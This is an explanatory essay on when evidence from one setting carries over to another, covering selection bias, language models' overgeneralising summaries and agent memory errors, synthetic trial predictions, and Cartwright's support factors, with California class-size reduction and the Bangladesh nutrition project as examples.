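An archive of successes fails this test because the outcome determines which cases are included. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that in such cases neither more data from the same source nor a better method will give the right answer. Their proof has the same form as the example of the two countries, with two models that produce identical selected data but describe different populations. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) draws the same conclusion for causal effects when the outcome directly affects selection.

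Even a partial record of failures can be useful, however. Suppose the tutoring archive holds all the successes and a random half of the failures. It then contains 18 successes and 1 failure with trained tutors, and 8 successes and 36 failures without. The success rates look too high, at 95% and 18% instead of 90% and 10%. But the odds of success, meaning successes per failure, are 18 with trained tutors and 8/36 without. The first is 81 times the second, exactly as in the full record of 100 towns. Bareinboim and colleagues note that this odds ratio can be recovered when only the outcome affects which cases enter the archive. The advisor could therefore still tell the council to ask whether its tutors are trained, even though it couldn't say how often tutoring works.

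Outside data can do more when something other than the outcome drives selection. Suppose evaluators prefer well-run programmes, so the archive covers all 20 towns with trained tutors and a random 20 of the other 80, whatever their results. The average gain in the archive is 5 points, which is too high. But if a national survey shows that only 20% of towns have trained tutors, the council can calculate 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 points, the correct average. The general formula is

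P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z, S = 1) P(z)

where do(x) means that someone sets the intervention to x, and z is a characteristic such as tutor training. The first factor comes from the archive and the second from the outside survey. The formula requires that, among cases with the same x and z, the outcome has no connection with being in the archive. Z must also deal with any other common causes of the intervention and the outcome, which a randomised trial already does.

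*Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) extends this approach to experiments with selection bias. In one example, a trial of a pneumonia drug includes 70% of severely ill patients but only 30% of those with mild illness. Assigning the drug at random doesn't make these patients representative. Researchers can estimate the drug's effect in all patients if they know how common severe illness is in the population and nothing else links selection to recovery.

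It is hard to know that no other difference matters. For the second Opower prediction, Allcott also reweighted the selected households to match outside figures, but the prediction was still 0.41 percentage points too high. Utilities differed in ways the household data didn't capture, such as ownership. A World Bank blog post about the study recommends that researchers routinely compare their sample with the population a programme should eventually serve. This comparison can reveal a problem only in characteristics that someone has measured.

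Choosing sites at random avoids the need to know every relevant characteristic. The effects at the 111 Opower sites had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points, so the average of ten randomly chosen sites would typically differ from the overall average by about 0.14 percentage points. Adding sites in the order they joined was much less useful, because the 46 that started after January 2012 saved only 1.05% on average. The running average therefore stayed too high until few sites were left to add.

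Random selection is expensive, and it works only if the chosen places agree to take part. The evaluators of a large American job-training programme in the 1980s hoped to pick sites at random, but only 16 of the 200 they approached agreed.

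## What language models lose when they summarise, remember and predict

Even if the archive held every tutoring trial, including the failures, a language model would still have to turn it into advice, and the detail about trained tutors could be lost in the process. The model might leave it out of a summary. An agent might save the lesson "use tutoring" from an earlier case without recording which towns the lesson came from. Or the advisor might skip the archive and have the model predict what tutoring would do in the council's town.

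### Summaries that claim more than the source

In the invented trials, tutoring raised reading scores by 10 points in towns with trained tutors. The summary "tutoring raises reading scores" sounds like the same finding but leaves out the trained tutors, so a council that reads only the summary has no reason to check whether its own tutors are trained.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often language models make this kind of change. Ten models summarised up to 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles. Across different prompts, settings and repeats, the models produced 4,900 summaries. A conclusion counted as generalised if it made an unquantified claim about a whole category, put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an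 action.

One abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, leaving out the dose, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The models' summaries of the same abstracts contained many more:

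| Model | Summaries with a generalised conclusion, out of 100 | The same, when told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The study's rate of overgeneralisation, calculated by subtracting the original 20, ranged from 26% to 73% for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. The Claude models' summaries were the closest to their sources.

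Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them worse, and overall it nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, though they haven't tested that explanation. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut those odds by 76%. Most people who use a chatbot through its website can't change that setting.

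Experts had already summarised the same 100 full articles for a digest called NEJM Journal Watch, so their summaries could be compared with the models'. The odds of containing a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained one, for example, about 68% of the models' would have, which is a little more than twice as many, not five times as many.

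In the blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study treats every departure from the abstract as an error, without separating exaggeration from plausible inference. On this view, summaries normally generalise. Peters and Chin-Yee say they didn't assess whether the broader claims were justified, and changing "raised" to "raises" is often harmless. But the experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles, so a shorter text doesn't have to make a broader claim. The council also needs to know where a finding came from, even if the broader claim turns out to be true.

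These results describe models from 2023 to early 2025, which are several generations old. Most of the newer models in that group overgeneralised more than the older ones, but that trend is not a reliable guide to the models of late 2026.

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions to 432 people and collected 100 sets of ratings from two more recent models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Some conclusions were generics, statements without a quantity, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Participants rated how broadly each conclusion applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Laypeople read the generics more broadly than most scientists did. The models' ratings were higher than the laypeople's, although the researchers had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings.

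An AI advisor could broaden a finding even when it copies the source word for word. A scientist may write "tutoring raises reading scores" and mean only the children in the trial, while the advisor uses the sentence as a claim about children everywhere.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the closest test of summarising by 2026 models, though it uses a different measure. It covers seven systems that search for sources and write long reports with citations. A claim is "smoothed" if the cited documents support part of it but the whole is stronger or broader than the evidence. One AI agent searches the cited documents for support, and another searches them for exceptions and limits. A judge model then scores the claim from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), where 3 or more means the claim is materially overstated.

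Across four sets of research questions, that was true of 23% to 32% of claims from GPT-5.6 Luna, 45% to 54% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% from Gemini Deep Research. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because a person who rescored a sample agreed with 62% of the judge's verdicts that a claim was materially overstated.

The models often reported a result without the particular setting it came from, or combined several findings into a conclusion that no study had tested. Smoothing was also more pronounced when they were asked to pick a winner, as when a council asks which reading programme is best. AVA checks that documents support each sentence, but this check could miss smoothing, because a claim can have a supporting passage in every source it cites and still leave out the exceptions.

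Part of the cause is that the systems rarely open the documents they cite. Luna opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results, and Luna's excerpts were typically under 600 characters long. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave the two models the full documents, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both.

| Share of claims materially overstated | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
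|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Instructions helped here, whereas asking for accuracy had backfired on most of the older models. The models, the wording and the measure all changed between the two studies, so it isn't clear which change made the difference. An advisor should read the whole tutoring report before summarising it, because a 600-character excerpt is unlikely to include the sentence about the tutors' training.

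### Lessons from past runs

Many AI agents also keep records of their own work. The system logs each step an agent takes on a task and whether the agent succeeded. Because logs are long, a language model condenses each into a short lesson, and the agent reads the relevant lessons before its next task. An advisor that worked this way might store a lesson after each recommendation.

The log usually records only whether the run succeeded or failed, not which of the many steps was responsible or whether the result was luck, so the explanation in the model's lesson is a guess.

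*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested what happens when a model writes a lesson from a result that was due to luck. The experiment used 256 synthetic tasks, such as exporting sales records, each with two tools that differed only in reliability. The better tool had worked in 80% to 93% of its recorded runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. A scripted agent used one of the tools, and the experimenter assigned a success or a temporary failure. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, using instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system. A fresh session of the same model saw the full reliability record, the result of the last run and one note from memory, and named the tool it would use next.

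In a sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84.2%) and the worse one in 145 of 240 (60.4%). One more failure should barely matter, since it would lower the better tool's success rate only to 83.8%.

Eleven models gave 90,084 answers. After a chance failure of the better tool, they chose the worse one in 11.6% of runs if they read the lesson from that failure. With an irrelevant note in its place they did so in 0.4% of runs, and with a lesson from a success also in 0.4%. Nakayashiki's main measure removes any effect the last result has without the lesson:

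(rate after failure − rate after success, with the lesson) − (the same difference, with an irrelevant note)

= (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The lesson had this effect only when it came with news of the failure. When models read the same lesson after a reported success, they chose the worse tool in 0.2% of runs.

Only part of the 11.2-point effect is clearly a mistake. The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the tasks where the record stated that failures were independent one-off events, and 18.1 points in the other half. Without that statement, a model could reasonably suspect that the tool had just broken, although the lesson gave it no new evidence of this.

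The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the conditions behind the main measure. One of Opus's lessons read, "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of 4.7 and 3.1 points. The table gives the rates for the other six models, including those under two revised instructions for writing lessons.

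| Worse tool chosen after a chance failure | Standard lesson | Told to judge the decision | One instruction for all results | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
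| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

In the first revision, the writer had to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand. This lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5% across all eleven models. The second revision replaced ReasoningBank's separate instructions for successes and failures with a single one, and had the writer say so if nothing needed to change, which lowered the rate to 3.1%. ReasoningBank's standard instruction for failures is to explain why the run failed and how to prevent it next time, which assumes that the agent did something wrong. Nakayashiki thinks this may explain the effect but didn't test it directly.

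Neither revision is a proven fix. Every failure in the experiment was temporary, so nobody knows whether the new instructions would also stop an agent from learning that a tool has really broken. The council would have the same worry about an advisor that treated every bad tutoring result as chance.

The next session applied some of the printed lessons where their condition didn't hold, much like a bad policy transfer. The lessons advised switching tools after an error within a run, but the session applied that advice to its first choice in a new run, before any error had occurred.

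This study doesn't demonstrate survivorship bias in AI agents. When the worse tool succeeded by luck, models that read the resulting lesson chose it again in 0.4% of runs, against 0.3% with an irrelevant note. The main measure was 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The harm came from failures that the agents remembered too well, whereas survivorship bias comes from missing failures. The models could also see the full record, which gave them evidence against the worse tool that an advisor with an archive of only successes would lack.

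Stored lessons can also cause trouble over many rounds. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a wrong rule can reproduce itself. The agent follows the rule, the log records what it did, and a model later extracts the same rule from that log. Deleting the original rule doesn't remove the logs it influenced. The paper's evidence for this loop is only suggestive, because it is an association between earlier and later rules.

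Wang and colleagues tested three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Storing rules alongside the raw logs gave a lower success rate than storing the logs alone in seven of the nine combinations of model and task type. With Llama-4-Scout on the science tasks, success fell from 20.0% to 7.2%. The two combinations where rules helped both used Gemma-4-31B. The researchers' preferred design stores only the logs, writes new guidance for each task when that seems useful, and then discards it. This design had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations.

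Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, keep the lessons but link each one to the run it came from. They first looked at 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved three times out of three without memory. A judge model traced 52% of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 70 of these, the item was wrong, and in 41 it was valid but the agent used it outside its scope. In the rest, the agent misused a valid item or overlooked a better one.

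The results for Agent Workflow Memory are especially relevant because this memory system draws its lessons only from successful runs. It accounted for 68 of the 355 failures. The judge attributed only 2 of them to a wrong item and 11 to a valid item applied outside its scope. The numbers are small, but they fit the council's problem, which is that a lesson from a success can be true where it was learned and still fail elsewhere.

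The links let an agent check a lesson against the original run before acting on it. With linked lessons, Lee and colleagues' agent failed 4.5% of the tasks it normally solved without memory, compared with 6.5% when it had the same lessons without links. Rerunning the agent without memory produced failures on 9.7% of these tasks, so some failures that seem to be caused by memory are just variation between runs. Average scores across the benchmarks rose from 79.5 without memory to 87.0 with lessons and 90.2 with linked lessons. The prompt for the linked version also told the agent when to consult the original run, which may account for some of the gain.

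A policy advisor can return to the original tutoring report whenever a stored lesson is vague or conflicts with another. If the report mentions trained tutors, the advisor knows to ask the council whether it has them.

### Predicting what an intervention will do

A language model can also answer the council without retrieving anything, by predicting the result from a description of the town and the programme. One way to do this is to use synthetic participants, where the model receives a description of one person at a time and predicts how that person would respond.

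*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) compared such predictions with the results of two trials that encouraged people to get vaccinated against COVID-19. The Swedish trial tested a payment of 200 kronor, about 20 dollars, and four kinds of message or reminder. The trial in rural Ghana tested a health message and two cash payments, each assigned to whole villages. For every participant, each model received a description of the setting, the person and the treatment, then gave a probability of vaccination. The researchers used GPT-4o and four smaller models whose weights anyone can download, so the results don't describe the strongest models of late 2026.

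Without data from the trial, the predicted vaccination rates were wrong by as much as 75 percentage points. A model can be wrong about the rates and still be right about the causal effect. If it predicted 90% vaccination with a payment and 85% without, and the true rates were 15% and 10%, both predictions would be 75 points too high, but the predicted effect of the payment, 5 points, would be correct.

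The predicted effects were often wrong too. The researchers trained the four smaller models on 87,680 records from eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys. These models predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points for the Swedish payment, when the real effect was 4.7. Their predictions depended heavily on how the prompt worded the treatment, although the wording made little difference to what people did.

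Batistoni and colleagues also trained the models on a pilot, a random 20% of the participants in Sweden and of the villages in Ghana, and tested them on a separate 60%. Most of the predicted vaccination rates then came within sampling error of the real ones. To judge the predicted effects, the researchers squared each error, averaged the squares and took the root. A forecast of "no effect" shows how this works. The five real effects in Sweden were 4.7, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and −2.1 points, so its typical error was

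√((4.7² + 0.1² + 0.5² + 0.8² + 2.1²) / 5) = 2.3 points

| Typical error in the effect, in percentage points | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Four smaller models as released | 2.3 to 24.7 | 2.0 to 44.5 |
| Trained on other vaccination studies | 8.0 to 19.1 | 1.1 to 22.1 |
| Trained on the pilot | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| Trained on other studies, then the pilot | 1.3 to 3.3 | 3.8 to 8.3 |
| The pilot's own estimates, with no model | 1.7 | 11.9 |
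| "No effect", with no model | 2.3 | 10.2 |

Training on the pilot made the models much less erratic, but it didn't make them clearly better than forecasts that use no model. Chance alone in the real results could produce a typical error of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana, so trials of this size can't show whether a model has learned anything about the effects.

The models had mostly copied the pilot. In Sweden, the raw difference between the payment and control groups in the pilot was 1.6 points, and the models trained on it predicted differences of 1.6 to 2.8 points. In Ghana, the prompts named the villages, so the models learned which of the pilot's villages had high vaccination rates. Knowing this was little help in predicting what would happen in other villages.

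The models had some success predicting which individuals in Sweden would get vaccinated, because the questionnaire had asked about attitudes to vaccines. Combining those predictions with real data made the trial's estimates about as precise as if its sample of 1,657 had been 15% larger. A simple regression on the same four questions did about as well. For the council, this suggests that if it tries tutoring in a few schools first, it should rely mostly on the results from those schools, since a model trained on them may add nothing.

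Two of the untrained models' forecasts look impressive, but the models may have been recalling published results. GPT-4o predicted an effect of 4.2 points for the Swedish payment, which is closer to the published estimate than to the 4.7 points in the test sample. Qwen3 32B had a typical error of only 2.0 points in Ghana and put the treatments in the right order. Both models finished training after the trials were published, and nobody outside the companies can inspect their training data. However, the Swedish trial appears in OLMo 2's public training data, and the OLMo models still didn't reproduce its results, so exposure to a trial doesn't by itself explain a good forecast.

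Batistoni and colleagues cite studies with better results, in which models trained on large collections of experiments predicted new participants' choices, and answers under new conditions of familiar studies, with considerable accuracy. They point out that this accuracy comes from groups of closely related studies, and that far smaller models trained on the same data achieve much of the same accuracy. The council would be asking for predictions about a new intervention in a new population, which is harder.

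The cleanest way to rule out recall is to make the prediction before the answer exists. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* had models predict an update to a guideline for treating a type of lymphoma before it was published, and their accuracy was 36.7% to 40%. The models struggled to combine many sources into a recommendation. Missing evidence doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, because the underlying trials were already public, the models could probably find them through web searches, and they were good at extracting data from trials. However, the models were predicting what a committee would advise, and a committee can also be wrong about what works.

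For the same reason, *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) draws on 744 published studies of real policies but uses only the 74 published in 2025 for its main test. It tests study design rather than forecasting. The model reads about a policy and its setting, then proposes how to find out whether the policy worked: which groups to compare, what to measure, what else to account for and which statistical method to use. A grader compares the proposal with the design in the published study.

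GPT-5.1 had the best score of any single model, 0.578 out of 1. Splitting the work among several AI agents, including one that criticised the design, raised the score to 0.665. GPT-5.1 chose the right method 49.3% of the time. Of the 74 studies, 42 used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that didn't, so always choosing it would have been right 57% of the time.

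These models are also no longer the newest, and a sound proposal can lose marks for differing from the published design. InterveneBench doesn't test whether models can predict the size of an effect. A high-scoring model might help the council plan a good trial of tutoring in its own schools, but the score wouldn't be a reason to believe its guess about how many points the children will gain.

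## What must be in place for an intervention to work

The council needs to know which details of the tutoring studies the 10-point gain depended on, since no advisor could pass on every detail for it to check. Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie wrote a practical guide to this problem for policymakers. *Evidence alone is not enough* (Hardie and Cartwright, 2012), which summarises the book's argument, distinguishes what is true from what is relevant. Even a complete encyclopaedia of true facts, they write, wouldn't help until someone had decided which of them bore on the decision. The fact that tutoring worked elsewhere is relevant to the council's town only with some account of what else tutoring needs in order to work.

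### Why one cause is rarely enough

The account they use comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, whose *Causes and Conditions* (1965) imagines a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. It wasn't sufficient either, since the house wouldn't have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. But it was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough to start the fire. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

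Weinberger (2014), in *Evidence-Based Policy*, a review of Cartwright and Hardie's book, puts this in a formula:

Y if and only if (X and B) or Z

Here X stands for the intervention, B for the support factors it needs, and Z for every other set of conditions that would produce the outcome Y. Suppose Y is a child learning to read by the end of the year, X is tutoring, and B is the tutor's training. Z might be a parent who reads with the child every evening. Tutoring makes no difference to a child whose tutor has no training, because B is missing. It also makes no difference to a child whose parent reads with them every evening, because Z is already present.

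Weinberger adds that only our practical interests separate the cause from its support factors. The council calls tutoring the cause because it is thinking of buying tutoring. A town that already had untrained tutors could just as well call training the cause.

*Knowing what we are talking about* (Cartwright 2013) again sets two conditions for relying on a result from elsewhere. The intervention must play the same causal role in the new setting, and the complete set of support factors must be present there. Weinberger notes that these conditions guarantee only that the intervention will help somebody, so it could meet both and still do more harm than good overall. A policymaker needs at least that guarantee before adopting a policy, and usually needs more.

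The size of the effect depends on support factors too. Cartwright treats b, the amount an intervention does for each participant in the algebra of a trial, as standing for all the support factors at once, so that each combination of them gives its own value of b:

average effect = Σ b × P(b)

where P(b) is the share of people whose support factors give an effect of size b. The four invented trials and the invented country of 100 towns had different averages, 7.5 and 2 points, only because trained tutors were more common in the trials. An average is sure to carry over only if every combination of support factors is as common in the target as in the source. Otherwise the two averages match by accident.

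Cartwright expects such matches to be rare, and thinks looking for one is wasteful anyway. The council should want the mix of trained and untrained tutors that works best, whatever the mix was in the trials. In this example, that means training all the tutors. She is equally critical of official advice, such as the US Department of Education's, to look for successful trials in "school settings similar to yours". Any two schools are similar in some ways, and the advice doesn't specify which similarities matter.

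### Smaller classes in California

Hardie and Cartwright recommend a horizontal search to find out what B contains, and use class size as their example. The policymaker works out how the intervention succeeded in the source and what other factors it needed there, then checks whether the target will have them.

The STAR experiment in Tennessee had shown that children in the first years of school did better in small classes, with the largest gains among inner-city and minority children. California's elementary classes were the largest in the United States, averaging 29 pupils, and its fourth graders had tied for last place in reading among 39 states. In July 1996, with a windfall of tax revenue from the dot-com boom, the state offered school districts $650 per pupil for classes of 20 or fewer from kindergarten to third grade.

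Districts moved fast, and *What We Have Learned About Class Size Reduction in California* (Bohrnstedt and Stecher, 2002), the final report of the official evaluation, describes the consequences. In three years the number of teachers in these grades rose by 46%, from 62,226 to 91,112. The share without full credentials rose from 1.8% before the reform to 12.5% in its second year, and most of the new uncredentialed teachers went to schools with the most disadvantaged pupils. Schools also needed rooms, so many moved special education classes out of full-sized classrooms, and others gave up space for music, sport or childcare.

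Hardie and Cartwright write that the policy failed in California because the average quality of teaching fell and the new classes displaced activities that also help children learn. A horizontal search would have identified qualified teachers and spare classrooms as support factors.

However, the advisor would have had to anticipate how the reform itself would affect the supply of qualified teachers. Before the reform, more than 98% of California's teachers in these grades had full credentials, so a check of the state's records in 1995 would have shown this support factor in place, but the reform then used it up. A trial in a limited number of schools doesn't exhaust a state's supply of teachers, so there is little reason to mention that supply in the trial's report. The council could have the same problem if its town has five trained tutors and the programme needs fifty.

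Bohrnstedt and Stecher call the evidence on whether the policy raised achievement "inconclusive". In 1998, third graders in smaller classes scored slightly higher than those in larger ones, after adjustment for differences between pupils and schools. RAND's *Class Size Reduction in California*, which covers the evaluation's 1998–99 findings, reports that pupils of all backgrounds made this small gain and kept it after returning to larger classes in fourth grade. By 2001 almost every eligible class had shrunk, which left no comparison group, so the evaluators compared year groups that had spent different amounts of time in small classes. Scores were rising across the state, but year groups with more time in small classes didn't consistently gain more. Because other reforms were also under way, the evaluators couldn't tell whether smaller classes had little effect or their method was too weak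 to detect it.

Results also varied within the state. The Public Policy Institute of California (2002) found that pupils in Los Angeles seemed to benefit little from smaller classes, and that some may have done worse. In the next five largest districts, test scores rose more than in the state as a whole.

The shortage of qualified teachers is well documented, and its effect on test scores is a plausible explanation, but the evaluation didn't establish it. Another possible explanation is that cutting classes to 20 pupils wasn't enough. Drawing on the Tennessee results, Bohrnstedt and Stecher recommended experiments with classes of 15 or fewer, taught by qualified teachers, for the most disadvantaged pupils. An archive would overstate its evidence if it recorded California as either a clear success or a clear failure caused by poor teachers.

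### Who controls the food

A horizontal search takes the description of the intervention for granted. A vertical search asks whether that description is the right one. The nutrition programme from Tamil Nadu, which Bangladesh copied with little success, shows why this matters. Cartwright works through three ways to state what the Indian programme demonstrated:

1. Better nutritional knowledge in mothers, plus food from the project, improves children's nutrition.
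2. Better nutritional knowledge in mothers, plus extra food for the child, improves it.
3. Better nutritional knowledge improves it if the person who has the knowledge gives the child extra food, controls what the family buys and who eats it, and puts the child's interests first.

All three could be true in Tamil Nadu. The first was false in Bangladesh, where families often fed a child the project's food in place of the usual meal, and someone else ate that meal. The second allows for that, but it still assumes that mothers decide what children eat. In rural Bangladesh men do the shopping, and a woman who lives with her mother-in-law usually defers to her at home. Only the third could be true in both countries. Hardie and Cartwright argue that if the planners had described the Indian programme as educating "the person in charge", they would have known to look for that person in Bangladesh.

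A new setting can even reverse an intervention's causal role. Cartwright gives the example of British fathers whom social workers press into attending parenting classes. The classes make some fathers better informed, but attending under pressure may publicly humiliate others, which could make them more aggressive towards their children.

Weinberger finds the line between the two searches less sharp than it looks. For Tamil Nadu, he writes an equation that amounts to

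child's health = a₁ + a₂ × earlier health + a₃ × B × E + a₄ × Z

where E is the mother's education in nutrition, B is the support factors for it, Z is other causes and the a's are constants. In the equation for Bangladesh, E and B refer to the mother-in-law. The mother's education doesn't appear, so it can't play the same causal role. But an analyst could also write one equation for both countries, with a term for each woman. The mother's education would then appear in both places, and Bangladesh would merely lack a support factor for it. The verdict depends on how the analyst sets up the equation. Weinberger prefers a single term for the education of whoever has power over the family's food, because it captures what the two countries share.

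The planners would still have to find the right description in advance. Weinberger asks why they should have generalised from "the mother" to "the person in power" rather than to "the person who supervises the child". The two descriptions are equally abstract and could both fit Tamil Nadu, so nobody could choose between them by looking only there, but they could refer to different people in Bangladesh.

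### What went wrong in Bangladesh

The original evaluations also complicate the mother-in-law account. The World Bank's *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?* draws on national survey data in which two-thirds of women decided alone what to cook, as did 42% of those who lived with their mother-in-law. But only 17% of married women in male-headed households were responsible for daily purchases. Husbands who controlled the shopping were probably a more common obstacle than mothers-in-law, since only a minority of women, though a sizeable one, lived with a mother-in-law.

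The World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005) attributes the disappointing results mainly to poor implementation and to mothers' lack of money and time, not to the influence of mothers-in-law. Implementation was especially poor in the training of the local women who weighed children and advised their mothers. When evaluators showed ten of these workers sample growth charts, none recognised the chart of a child who was growing adequately. About 70% of the children who qualified for extra food didn't get it, and over a third of the mothers whose children did get it said nobody had talked to them about nutrition. Lack of money and time also made it hard for mothers to act on what they knew. In the project areas, 94% of women knew they should avoid hard work during pregnancy, but only 53% managed to.

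An earlier evaluation in Tamil Nadu had found that the quality of the workers' training mattered there. Bangladesh seems to have lacked a support factor similar to the one the council should worry about, so a horizontal search would have been as useful as a vertical one.

Evaluators disagreed about how badly the project did, but "little effect" is more accurate than "no effect". The project's own evaluation found that severe malnutrition among young children fell by 61% between 1996 and 2003 while moderate malnutrition rose by 21%, but the difference from other areas was significant only at the midterm. Save the Children found 11% severe malnutrition inside the project areas and 12% outside, and a study for the government also found no difference. The World Bank reanalysed the data with better-matched comparison areas and found that the project made moderate malnutrition 2.5 percentage points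 lower at the midterm, but only 1.2 points lower at the end. Extra food did help the most malnourished children.

Part of the shrinkage may have occurred because children outside the project areas were eating better too. Bangladesh's rice harvests grew quickly in the late 1990s, and rice became cheaper in real terms. In Mackie's terms, Z became more common, which left less for the project to add. A search for support factors can miss this, because everything the project needed was still in place. In the World Bank's impact evaluation, the estimated cost of simply giving rice to families with children was about $2,200 per life saved, compared with $4,100 for the project by the end.

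### Where the list of support factors stops

Cartwright's argument requires a complete set of support factors, and critics can fairly ask how anyone would know that a list was complete. In his fire example, Mackie names flammable material and the missing sprinkler, then adds that there are no doubt quite a number of others. Tutoring needs trained tutors, quiet rooms, children who turn up, and a language that tutor and child both speak, as well as conditions present almost everywhere, such as oxygen.

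A longer list of conditions is not necessarily better. Cartwright discusses Moving to Opportunity, an American housing experiment whose researchers warned that the results applied only to families like those in the study, who lived in high-rise public housing in the mid-1990s, were interested in moving and were organised enough to complete an application. She calls this list a "potpourri". The researchers seemed to have included whatever came to mind, and she asks why they left out where the cities were.

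Mackie himself limits the list by using the causal field, the range of cases that a question is about. The virus is part of the answer to "What causes influenza?" if the question is about all human beings, but part of the background if the question is why some people exposed to the virus fall ill and others don't. The council is asking why tutoring works in some towns and not in others, so it can leave out oxygen, which every town has.

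Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025), in *Does this policy work here?*, offer a more practical method, in which policymakers draw the steps from policy to outcome and list, for each step, the support factors it needs, the "derailers" that could stop it and the safeguards against them. For a tax on sugary drinks, one step is that higher prices reduce sales. If this happens because people dislike paying more, shoppers have to notice the higher price and mind it more than they would enjoy the drink. If it happens because the price reminds people that sugar is unhealthy, they have to connect the price with the tax, remember the health warnings and care about their health. The list is manageable because it covers only what a particular step needs.

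Their stopping rule is "plausible changeability". A factor belongs on the list if it might realistically change in a way that helps or hinders the policy. Anything more stable can be left off as long as it allows the step to happen. This is sensible, but it relies on someone noticing when a stable feature doesn't allow the step. The division of labour in Bangladeshi families was unlikely to change during the project, so planners who took it for granted would have left it off the list. To catch such oversights, Hardie and Cartwright suggest a "premortem", though they make no theoretical claims for it. Planners imagine that the policy has failed, then ask how.

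An incomplete list of support factors matters much less when ruling a policy out. As Weinberger points out, a horizontal search is better at ruling policies out than at justifying them. If tutoring can't work without trained tutors and the town has none, the council can reject it even if it has overlooked other factors. If the town does have them, some other necessary factor may still be missing. Even with a complete list, the council wouldn't know how much the effect changes when a support factor is weaker in one place than in another. Weinberger imagines a California with enough teachers to go ahead with the policy, but fewer per pupil than Tennessee. Better teachers might make up for the difference, or the classes might still be too large for good teaching to help.

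### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel describes a deeper difficulty, which he calls the extrapolator's circle. The council wants to use results from other towns because it doesn't know what tutoring would do in its own. Before it can rely on them, it has to show that its town is similar in the ways that matter. But if showing this requires already knowing how tutoring works in the council's town, the other towns' results are redundant. Cartwright and colleagues raise a related puzzle. Researchers usually run a trial because they don't know all the factors that influence the outcome, so it is unclear how they can tell which similarities matter.

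Steel replies that partial knowledge of the target can be enough. Researchers can learn the steps of a mechanism in the source, then compare source and target only at the steps where they are likely to differ. The council can check whether its tutors are trained before any child is tutored. Planners in Bangladesh could have found out who bought the food before the project handed any out. Both facts can be learned without knowing the intervention's effect in the target, so the reasoning is not circular.

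This reply assumes that someone knows which steps mattered in the original setting. Weinberger suggests testing that directly with causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect travels along each path. Cartwright and Hardie describe a nurse who could detect a disease in infants unusually early and believed the signs were changes in colour, activity and appetite. Researchers could measure how much each sign contributed to the nurse's diagnoses. If colour contributed most, other people who can see the colour change could probably make similar diagnoses. Such studies are harder to design than ordinary trials because setting the middle step at random cuts its link to the original cause, and that link is part of what researchers want to measure.

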